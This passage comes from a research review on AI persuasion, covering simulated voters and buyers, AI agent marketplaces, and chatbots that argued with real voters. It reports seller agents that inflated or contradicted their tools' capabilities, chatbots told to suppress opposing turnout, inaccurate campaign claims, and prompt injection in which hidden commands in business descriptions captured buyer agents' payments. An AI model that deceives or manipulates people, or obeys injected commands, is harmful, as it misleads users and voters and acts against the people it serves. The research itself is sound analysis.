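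| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

Backfires were rare with every persuader, but the attitude test counts a voter as persuaded whether they move by the smallest possible step or change sides. GPT-5.2 and Doubao both succeeded in about 82% of conversations, yet Doubao moved the voter about a third further on average.

Every model succeeded more than half the time in the voting test, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the potential for this kind of manipulation is widespread. But half is not a natural threshold, and the rates were published without a control group for comparison. The models also rank quite differently in the two tests. Doubao had the lowest success rate in the attitude test and the highest in the voting test, and the correlation between the two rates across all ten models is only about 0.14.

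Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were not consistently better. Doubao and GPT-5.2, both reasoning models, finished first and last in the voting test. By Liu and colleagues' classification, the four reasoning models and the six standard ones both averaged 81%. That classification is somewhat inconsistent, because they list Gemini 3 Pro as a standard model but later discuss it as a reasoning one. Counting it as a reasoning model would put that group ahead, at 83% against 79%, but the gap is small compared with the differences within each group. Larger models did not always do better either. Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, beat Kimi K2, which has a trillion, by 20 percentage points.

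The choice of voter probably matters as much as the choice of persuader. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to compliance, since companies train models to please users and a model playing a voter may give in for the same reason. They tried to reduce this compliance in two Qwen models by training them on 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which GPT-4o had added reasoning and personality traits, and then rewarding them for resisting persuasion. Against the same eight persuaders, the smaller model's average shift fell from 3.56 to 1.34, a reported drop of 62%. (The eight scores before training actually average 3.33, so the drop is nearer 60%.) The larger model's shift fell by 49%. However, the reward also favoured holding firm on topics where the model had strong views, whatever the quality of the opposing argument, so the training may have partly taught the models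 to resist good arguments too.

Changing one word in a persona can change a model's reaction. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. When playing a typical social media user, the models gave ordinary tweets an average of 2.9 and tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear an average of 2.1. The latter scored 2.4 when the prompt described the user as "left-leaning" and 3.4 when it described the user as "right-leaning". These ratings measure endorsement rather than a change of mind, but they suggest that a persuader's results will depend heavily on the target's assigned persona.

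### Bayesian persuasion

Scores like these cannot separate a good argument from a trick. Economists have studied a stricter case called Bayesian persuasion, whose theory Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. A sender chooses a policy for releasing information. The receiver knows the policy, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence), and then acts in their own interest. Even when the receiver reasons correctly in this way, the sender can benefit from choosing how to release information.

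In a simple example, a seller's products are good with probability 0.3, and a buyer buys only if the probability that a product is good is at least 0.5. A seller who says nothing or praises every product sells nothing, because the buyer learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.3. A seller who praises only the good products sells 30% of the stock.

The seller can double that by praising every good product and also 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 products, 300 are good and 700 are bad, so the seller praises 300 of each. For a product that the seller praises, Bayes' rule gives:

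P(good | praise) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the buyer to buy, so the seller sells 60% of the stock. If the seller praised any more of the bad products, the probability would drop below 0.5 and the seller would lose every sale.

The seller cannot do better than 60% because the buyer's beliefs must average to the starting probability of 0.3. The buyer believes 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The seller does best by bringing the buyer exactly to the threshold as often as this average allows, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time. The general theory uses a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, with the lowest concave curve that never dips below it. The height of that curve at the starting belief is the highest average payoff the sender can achieve. In this example, the curve rises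 in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

The strategic seller gains at the buyer's expense. Suppose a good product is worth $1 more than its price and a bad one $1 less, which would explain the buyer's threshold of 0.5. Over 1,000 products, the buyer then gains $300 with the honest seller and nothing with the strategic seller.

It is not obvious whether this counts as deception. The buyer knows the policy and the correct odds, and so forms no false belief. But the theory assumes that the seller is bound to the policy, as a testing laboratory might be if it published a lenient pass mark. Few sellers can bind themselves this way. A seller whose praise already works has a strong incentive to praise the other 400 bad products too, and a buyer who still trusted the old odds would then be deceived.

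Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a test on this theory. A sender model argues for a claim from collections of human debates, and a receiver model, Llama-3.1-8B, picks one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuasion gain is the number of steps the receiver moves towards the claim. Over 475 test cases, DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender, gained an average of only 0.23 steps in one round of argument but 1.27 in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 in three rounds and GPT-4o 0.62, while three models with seven or eight billion parameters gained between 0.23 and 0.42. Cheng and You divide 1.27 by seven and describe it as 18% of the scale, but a seven-point scale has only six steps, so the correct figure is 21%.

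As in the Shanghai tests, the results depended heavily on which model was the target. One round of persuasion from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 steps, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. That difference is larger than any difference between the persuading models.

Cheng and You also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more the further its arguments moved the receiver. Its three-round gain against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of models more than twice its size. The training carried over fairly well to Mistral, where the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, but barely to a Qwen receiver (0.80 to 0.87). The sender therefore seems to have learned more than the weak spots of one receiver, though perhaps not much more.

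Some of the results fit the theory, which predicts that persuasion is most useful when a modest change in belief can change a decision. The gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim. The larger models also varied their messages more from round to round. Cheng and You interpret this as strategic disclosure, but it could also reflect ordinary debating skill.

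The setting is looser than the theory in two ways that matter for honesty. The sender is not bound to a policy, and most of the claims are matters of opinion, with no product whose quality can be checked afterwards. Cheng and You present their framework as persuasion without deception, and the senders' most common strategies did rely on evidence and credibility. But the training, like El and Zou's, takes no account of whether the sender's claims are true. To check the receiver's behavior, 45 people read 149 conversations and mostly found that it changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This does not show that the same arguments would have persuaded the readers themselves.

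### Marketplaces of AI buyers and sellers

In the theory, the seller faces one perfectly rational buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a market with many buyers and sellers, all of them AI agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf. Customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included every item and amenity on their list. If it did, the customer's benefit was the order's value, set at twice its average price, minus the price paid.

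To test manipulation, the researchers rewrote some business descriptions. They gave one restaurant a false Michelin listing and a false James Beard nomination. To other descriptions, they added claims of 50,000 satisfied customers or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. In the last group, they used prompt injection, which hides commands to the customer's agent inside ordinary text. The mild version was a command to choose the restaurant, and the strong version was an emergency announcement with accusations of E. coli outbreaks and fraud against named competitors.

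The table shows the models' responses alongside a second weakness, their tendency to accept the first offer they received. The first-offer rates come from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post, except GPT-4.1's, which comes from the paper's contractor market.

| Buyer's model | Fake credentials, fake reviews, scare stories | Prompt injection | First offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 93% |
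| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version worked in part | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Captured all payments | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear effect, mainly from credentials and reviews | Captured all payments | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, mainly from credentials and reviews | Captured all payments | 100% |

The three most resistant models typically made less than 1.0 of a possible 3.0 payments to manipulative businesses. Gemini resisted less well in the restaurant market, where strong injection seems to have cut payments to the honest restaurants to 1.6 out of 3. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, paid anyone so rarely that its results can't be used to judge the effect of manipulation.

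These experiments are small. The first-offer rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. The tactics were also easy to dismiss. A customer's satisfaction depended on the menu, the amenities and the price, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring boasts about awards. False claims are harder to resist when they concern what the customer wants.

Buyers' tendency to accept the first offer may matter more in practice than any of the boasts. Bansal and colleagues report that first offers had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. Where buyers behave this way, a business gains more from replying quickly than from offering a better product or telling a more convincing lie.

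Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a successor from May 2026, tests agents that haggle over a price. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. A deal at $60 scores 1 for the buyer's agent, a deal at $80 scores 0.5 and a deal at $100 scores 0. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly always reached a deal, but their scores were at or close to zero. GPT-4.1 mostly failed because it made little effort to negotiate. The three newer models gathered information and made counter-offers in about 90% of their negotiations, but still conceded nearly all the possible savings. Explicit instructions to advance the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12. Manipulative sellers reduced scores little further because they were already so low. Gemini 3 Flash played every seller and always opened above the buyer's limit, so the scores may partly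 reflect that opponent.

In *Toolflation* (October 2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the false claims were about exactly what buyers wanted. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store and ran each on 30 products or accounts, so they knew in advance which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform, such as a product's bestseller rank. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each question from descriptions of at most 300 characters, which seller agents rewrote before each of 19 rounds. The sellers were told to get their tools chosen more often, with no mention of rivals or honesty, and each could see a real sample of its tool's output.

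All five seller models claimed more and more for their tools, and advertised data that the tools mostly failed to return. They differed greatly in how often they contradicted the sample they could see. On Amazon, the human vendors' own descriptions contained 0.5 to 0.7 such contradictions on average, depending on which model counted them. Four of the seller models finished at 0.8 or less, hardly worse than the human vendors, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash finished at 4.7. The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool by the end.

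| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

A fall in this share does not always hurt buyers. With the first four seller models, the lost choices went to other capable tools, and buyers got answers about as often as before. In 11 of those 16 markets they did slightly better, probably because a detailed list of what a tool returns is useful even if it is somewhat exaggerated. The shares are also averages over two buyer agents, which could make very different choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the seller on Amazon, one buyer chose the best tool 90% of the time and the other chose it 8% of the time.

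The Gemini sellers copied the most successful descriptions until the tools all sounded alike, and buyers chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of questions answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. A database of sellers' contact details won customers whenever its description presented it as a product scraper, even though it could not answer any of the questions.

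This is roughly what theory predicts for sellers who are free to lie. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they are free to make and the buyer cannot check them. Every seller makes whatever claim sells, so buyers learn nothing from the claims. Surprisingly, four of the five models held back even though exaggeration could be profitable. A one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tool returns was enough to restrain Gemini too. That safeguard works only if vendors include it, and Tang and colleagues cite other 2026 work in which AI merchants invented product features even after being told to be honest. They suggest that stores publish each tool's actual record beside its description.

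Tang and colleagues deliberately left out vendor names and usage figures, so buyers could not learn whom to trust. Other simulations include reputation. The buyers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) discover a product's true quality only after paying, but can consult seller ratings and, in some versions, warranties. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested how well ratings protect buyers in a used-car market with 12 sellers, some of whom advertised poor cars as good ones. When three sellers were dishonest, they took less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were, they took 10% to 17%, despite being three-quarters of the sellers. Buyers avoided dishonest sellers partly by declining to buy, and bids fell from about ten per round to six, so some honest sellers probably lost business too. Setting up the buyers' agents to be more sceptical turned heavy losses into nearly breaking even,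 but some of the bad cars still sold.

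## How far simulated audiences respond as people do

A simulated buyer or voter is a useful stand-in only if the messages that persuade it would also persuade people. El and Zou checked this only for product descriptions. Other researchers have compared simulated and human reactions more directly. Language models predict the average result of an experiment fairly well, but they are poor at predicting which argument will change a particular person's mind. The models' errors matter most when a persuader learns from the simulated reactions.

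### The same arguments, shown to people and to models

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the successful reply a delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these awards as a record of real persuasion. From discussions of 2,262 posts, they took 3,016 replies that earned a delta without any further back-and-forth, and paired each with a reply to the same post that earned none. Eight language models each played the poster, reading one reply at a time and deciding whether it had changed their view.

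Half of the replies had worked, so random guessing would be right half the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which played all 20 of El and Zou's characters, was the worst at 54%. Chen and colleagues report these results as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. With equal numbers of successes and failures, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so GPT-5.5 scores 2 × 0.589 − 1 = 0.178 and GPT-4o mini scores 0.079.

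The models made different kinds of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had changed the poster's view, but also 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% and 27%, respectively. Chen and colleagues then asked each model to stop playing the poster and predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the poster's view. All eight models accepted fewer replies. Gemini's acceptance rate for the same replies fell from 80% to 20%, while its accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that a model is more inclined to give in when it faces the argument directly, which fits the compliance that the Shanghai researchers suspected in their simulated voter.

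A success rate from a simulated audience therefore means little by itself, because prompting the simulated voter differently might have changed the Shanghai success rates by tens of percentage points.

The low agreement may not be due entirely to the models. They were given only the post and no other information about the poster, and people with the same opinion can differ in what would change their minds. The comparison also doesn't show how well other people would do at the same prediction. Some of the "failed" replies may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. But the collection dates from 2016, so some of these discussions may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier.

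Such noise lowers agreement but does not explain why people and models responded to different features of the text. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a feature was associated with more persuasion, and a ratio below 1 with less.

| Feature | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares few words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
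| Confident words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Lists or bullet points in the reply | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (no clear effect) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Length and links helped a reply most with both people and models. The two disagreed most clearly about new material, which helped a reply with people and hurt it with models. Their odds ratios for formatting are almost the same, although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to it. The models' figure was statistically significant because it pools eight models' judgements and so rests on far more data.

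How well the models matched people depended on the type of appeal in a reply, but not on whether the claim under debate was one of fact, value or policy. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded the poster 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time on average, though there were only about 60 such replies. The evidence is firmer for the more than 900 replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility, which persuaded the poster 57% of the time and the models 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience.

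### A simulator with a network of beliefs

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue against each participant's view over a whole conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after every message. Some discussed a general claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and others a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. The main comparison was between 162 people who heard arguments about the statement they were rating and a control group of nine. The first group's ratings moved significantly further than the controls', but nine people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

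The researchers grouped 84 conversations by how the repeated ratings changed over time. In one group, 44 people ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, while the other 40 ended about 44 points closer, a difference that averages would hide. The second group typically moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back.

An ordinary prompted model reads the conversation so far and writes a plausible reply, without keeping a separate record of what its character believes. Moore and colleagues built a simulated person whose beliefs are recorded in a Bayesian network, which gives each belief a probability and specifies how it depends on others. They used a separate network for each of 27 statements, with three or four related beliefs on average.

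After each message from the persuader, a language model (GPT-5.4 mini) splits the message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects, how strongly, and in which direction. It also scores each claim for logic, emotion and credibility. The simulator then nudges those beliefs up or down, giving more weight to the type of appeal this simulated person is susceptible to, and updates the network. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

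An invented example shows how a change in one belief affects another. Suppose a simulated person thinks it 40% likely that short videos damage attention. If they do, the person thinks it 80% likely that social media are making people stupid, and otherwise 30% likely. The person's overall belief that social media are making people stupid is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. If a message about attention raises the first belief to 60%, the second rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is half as large an increase.

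The researchers compared this simulator with a plainly prompted model and with a model whose prompt described the network but which did no updating.

| Test | Belief network | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score, 0–100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Average error in predicting a person's beliefs, 0–1 scale | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
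| Difference between arguing for and against a statement | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats a slogan | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |

The belief network closed the whole gap in human-likeness scores between plain prompting and real people. The scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations from each source. This is fairly weak evidence, because it is disputed whether language models know how people react.

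The prediction test used a separate group of about 80 people, who rated the main statement and related beliefs before and after talking with GPT-5. Each simulator started from beliefs similar to a person's, and its final beliefs were compared with that person's. The network's error was less than 2% smaller than the plain prompt's, and the test covered only one statement. The "real people" figure in that row is the error from using one participant to predict another who had started with similar beliefs. It was slightly larger than any simulator's error, which suggests that matching individuals would be hard for any method, including in the ChangeMyView test.

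The slogan test is the best argument for the network. In this test, the persuader wrote only "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the statement, and repeated this every turn. The slogan moved both prompted models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it raised the plainly prompted model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

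The slogan's rank among the six persuaders also varied with the simulated target. It came second against the plainly prompted model, last against the belief network, and first against the model with the network in its prompt, ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other leading models. Nobody in the study tried the slogan on people, but it would be surprising if they found one repeated sentence more persuasive than the arguments of five leading models. Rankings of persuaders, including the Shanghai one, may therefore depend partly on the quirks of the model that plays the target.

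### Why average effects are easier to predict

The results are much better for whole experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in the United States. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the texts in each experiment, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across 476 effects the correlation was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. It stayed high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing results from its training data. The economist Steve Bickley reports that the work later appeared in *Nature*.

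A model can predict average effects with a correlation of 0.85 and still perform near chance on ChangeMyView, because averaging over many people cancels out most of what is peculiar to each of them. The correlation also depends on how much the real effects vary. Suppose the real effects in a varied set of experiments have a standard deviation of 4 points (roughly, their typical distance from the average), and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The correlation between predicted and real effects is then 4/√(4² + 2.5²) = 0.85. If the model instead has to compare 20 versions of one sales pitch, whose real effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to 1/√(1² + 2.5²) = 0.37. Hewitt and Ashokkumar's group did find lower correlations in a second archive of "megastudies", which compare many treatments within one study,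 although expert forecasters did no better there.

GPT-4 also made the effects too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common problem and cites a project by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 psychology and management studies with simulated participants. Up to 81% of the main effects were statistically significant and in the right direction, but up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people also became significant. A researcher who tested a useless message on this audience could therefore conclude that it worked.

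Political campaigns need predictions for particular groups of voters, which pose extra difficulties for simulations. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, examined surveys of "digital twins", models that are given information about a real person and answer as that person. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports another study in which digital twins did not reproduce the views of the people they copied. Earlier work was more favourable. In one study cited by Hullman and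 colleagues, twins built from long interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

Researchers often check a simulation against some human results and then use it for new questions. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, explain that two conditions would make this safe. The model must not have seen the test questions or similar ones in training, which would inflate its score. Its errors also must not shift the estimate of the quantity under study, and high accuracy does not guarantee this. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

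The second condition can easily fail in persuasion research. A simulated audience might rate pitches full of credentials 5 points too high and emotional pitches 5 points too low. With equal numbers of each, its average error would be zero, but it would misjudge the difference between the two styles by 10 points. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest an error in this direction.

Hullman and colleagues prefer a method that measures the model's errors on real people and subtracts them. The formula for an average is:

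corrected mean = human mean − λ × (simulated mean for the same people − simulated mean for the larger simulated sample)

If 200 people rate a pitch at 54 on average, and the model's predictions average 60 for those people and 61 for 10,000 further simulated people, the corrected figure with λ = 1 is 54 − (60 − 61) = 55, which removes the model's 6-point bias. Researchers set λ lower when the model predicts people badly, so that its predictions have less influence on the result.

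So far, adding simulated responses to human ones has only slightly reduced the number of people a study needs. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions would have been. At best, then, it took about 78 simulated decisions to add as much precision as one more human decision. The method could still save money where recruiting people is expensive and simulation is nearly free, but it needs a human sample first.

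### When the persuader learns from its judge

The texts in Hewitt and Ashokkumar's archive came from researchers who had not selected them to score well with GPT-4, which overestimated the effects of some and underestimated others. Training a persuader on a simulated audience keeps the messages that score highest, which in effect also selects for the simulator's overestimates. The score alone doesn't show whether people would like a message or the simulator overrates it.

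For the 20 sales pitches, the real differences had a standard deviation of 1 point and the simulator's errors had one of 2.5, so real differences account for only 1/(1 + 2.5²), or 14%, of the variation in simulated scores. A pitch that scored 5 points above average in simulation should do only about 0.7 points better than average with people.

Training goes further than picking one winner, because each round produces more messages like the previous winners. If the simulator overrates credentials, the persuader learns to include more of them, which might even make it less persuasive to people. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to credibility were associated with slightly smaller changes in people's views, both in their own data and in 750 earlier debates, though both associations are weak. A persuader trained hard enough against one of the prompted targets might stop making arguments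 altogether and repeat a slogan.

Moore and colleagues warn that a simulator that responds differently from people can systematically favour the wrong strategies when used as a training target. Their belief network resists the slogan, but it may have other weaknesses, because a language model still estimates how strongly each claim supports the persuader's side, and a persuader could learn which phrasings inflate those estimates. Building a separate network for every topic may also be impractical at scale.

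El and Zou's experiment is some evidence that moderate training does not run into this problem. After a single pass through the training texts, Llama's gain with simulated shoppers carried over to people, even though GPT-4o mini agrees poorly with individuals on ChangeMyView. Longer or more intensive training might not carry over as well. The gains from Cheng and You's reinforcement learning transferred fairly well from one simulated receiver to another, but this is a weak test. Chen and colleagues found that models agree with each other considerably more than with people, so two models may share the same weakness. The missing experiment would train a persuader against a simulator for progressively longer and test it on people at each stage, to find when the simulated gains stop carrying over.

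### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated audiences are well suited to early drafts of a study or campaign. They can expose a confusing question, suggest hypotheses and cut 50 candidate messages to a handful for a test with people. If the simulation picks ineffective messages, the human test will show that they don't work, but it won't reveal the good ones the simulation discarded. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly finds simulated participants unreliable as substitutes for people and focuses on using model predictions alongside human data.

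Simulation is also a reasonable way to see what a persuader writes under pressure. El and Zou counted the product details their models invented, and the models wrote those details whether or not the simulated shoppers were realistic. But the claim that real customers would push a model in the same direction needs evidence from real customers.

The evidence does not support using simulated audiences to estimate how many votes or sales a model would win, to rank persuaders with similar scores, or to predict how a particular group of voters will react. It also does not support calling a model safe because simulated people resisted it. If models underreact to emotional appeals, a test with simulated targets could miss the guilt and fear that make some manipulation effective. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their view, and that tests with simulated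 users can be no better than the realism of the simulation. They therefore measured the effects of manipulation on more than 10,000 people.

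## Chatbots that argued with voters in the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland

On 4 December 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers published experiments in which chatbots argued about politics with real people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change which candidate people preferred in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Both found that a few minutes of conversation changed people's opinions, especially when the chatbot made many factual claims. In the British experiments, the most persuasive settings also tended to produce a larger share of false claims.

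### Three rounds of messages about a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They also named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. The chatbot received the person's preference and instructions to stay respectful and fact-based. Its second goal was to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to.

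Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris. Likely Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved 1.51 points towards Trump. Conversations about policy had more effect than those about personality.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). The chatbots there moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. Participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

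| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Gain in share intending to vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each gain compares people who heard arguments for a candidate with people who heard arguments for the rival, so it combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. The effect of a single chatbot is smaller. The share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump one.

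The largest shifts were among 501 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One referee, in the reports and replies that *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), puts the change in support at roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and somewhat less about Harris, so a chatbot had little to add. That difference might also explain why arguments for Harris worked better than those for Trump.

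The chatbots' attempts to discourage voting failed. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4, but neither significantly changed the likelihood among the other candidate's supporters. At least half of the participants had put their likelihood at 100 before the conversation, so their answers could only stay the same or fall.

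About 34% of the effect on American preferences remained after 41 days, or about one point of an initial 3-point shift. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in Britain remained after a month. Neither study followed people for many months or compared the chatbots with expert human persuaders.

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the American shift was not huge but was substantially bigger than expected from video adverts. Two of the *Nature* paper's referees, Vargiu and Nai (2025), wrote in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, on a realistic estimate, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues were more cautious in their replies to the referees, writing that the American effects were not much larger than those of traditional adverts. The figures for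 adverts also came from earlier experiments with different participants.

### Facts, and how many of them were true

Lin and colleagues sorted the chatbots' techniques into 27 strategies. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. But this correlation can't show that chatbots were persuasive because they used facts, and a referee asked for an experiment. Lin and colleagues therefore told some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to argue without facts or evidence, and these chatbots mostly told stories instead.

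Without facts, the chatbots changed preferences much less in both countries. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised its candidate's share of vote intentions by 7.2 points with facts and 2.5 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant for the pro-Carney chatbot or either Polish one.

Another referee objected that the no-facts prompt also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The comparison shows that a chatbot persuades less when it is denied both facts and reasoning, but not how much each contributes. The result is still hard to reconcile with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which predict that people will dismiss facts that threaten their political loyalties. The chatbots changed preferences most among people who had opposed the candidate the chatbot supported.

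Lin and colleagues checked the claims with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and a politically balanced group of human raters. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more claims that were inaccurate. They also compared opening messages from 12 models and found the same gap between arguments for Trump and for Harris. Vargiu and Nai think the gap may come from imbalances in the information encoded in the models, since the instructions to stay factual were the same for both sides.

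Some of the ratings involved judgement. One chatbot said Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to substantial economic growth. Perplexity rated this inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. That dispute is more about who deserves credit than about facts. It was easier to check the claim that Harris had shown "unwavering commitment" on issues where she had changed her position. Part of the gap may depend on what a fact-checker counts as misleading.

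Inaccuracy did not appear to make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personality. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Lin and colleagues did not vary accuracy at random.

### The levers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 42,357 people, all adults in the United Kingdom recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Some took part more than once, so the number of participants is usually given as 76,977. As in most such studies, participants rated a statement before and after the conversation, and there was a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had at most ten turns.

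As with GPT-4o, a conversation with GPT-4.5 persuaded people more than a written message from the same model, in this case by 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues then varied four features of the chatbots, which they call levers.

| Lever | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | Chatbot has information about the participant | 0.4 |
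| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" (paraphrased) | 2.3 |
| Post-training | Reward model added to two Llama models | 2.3 |
| Post-training | Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Post-training | Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
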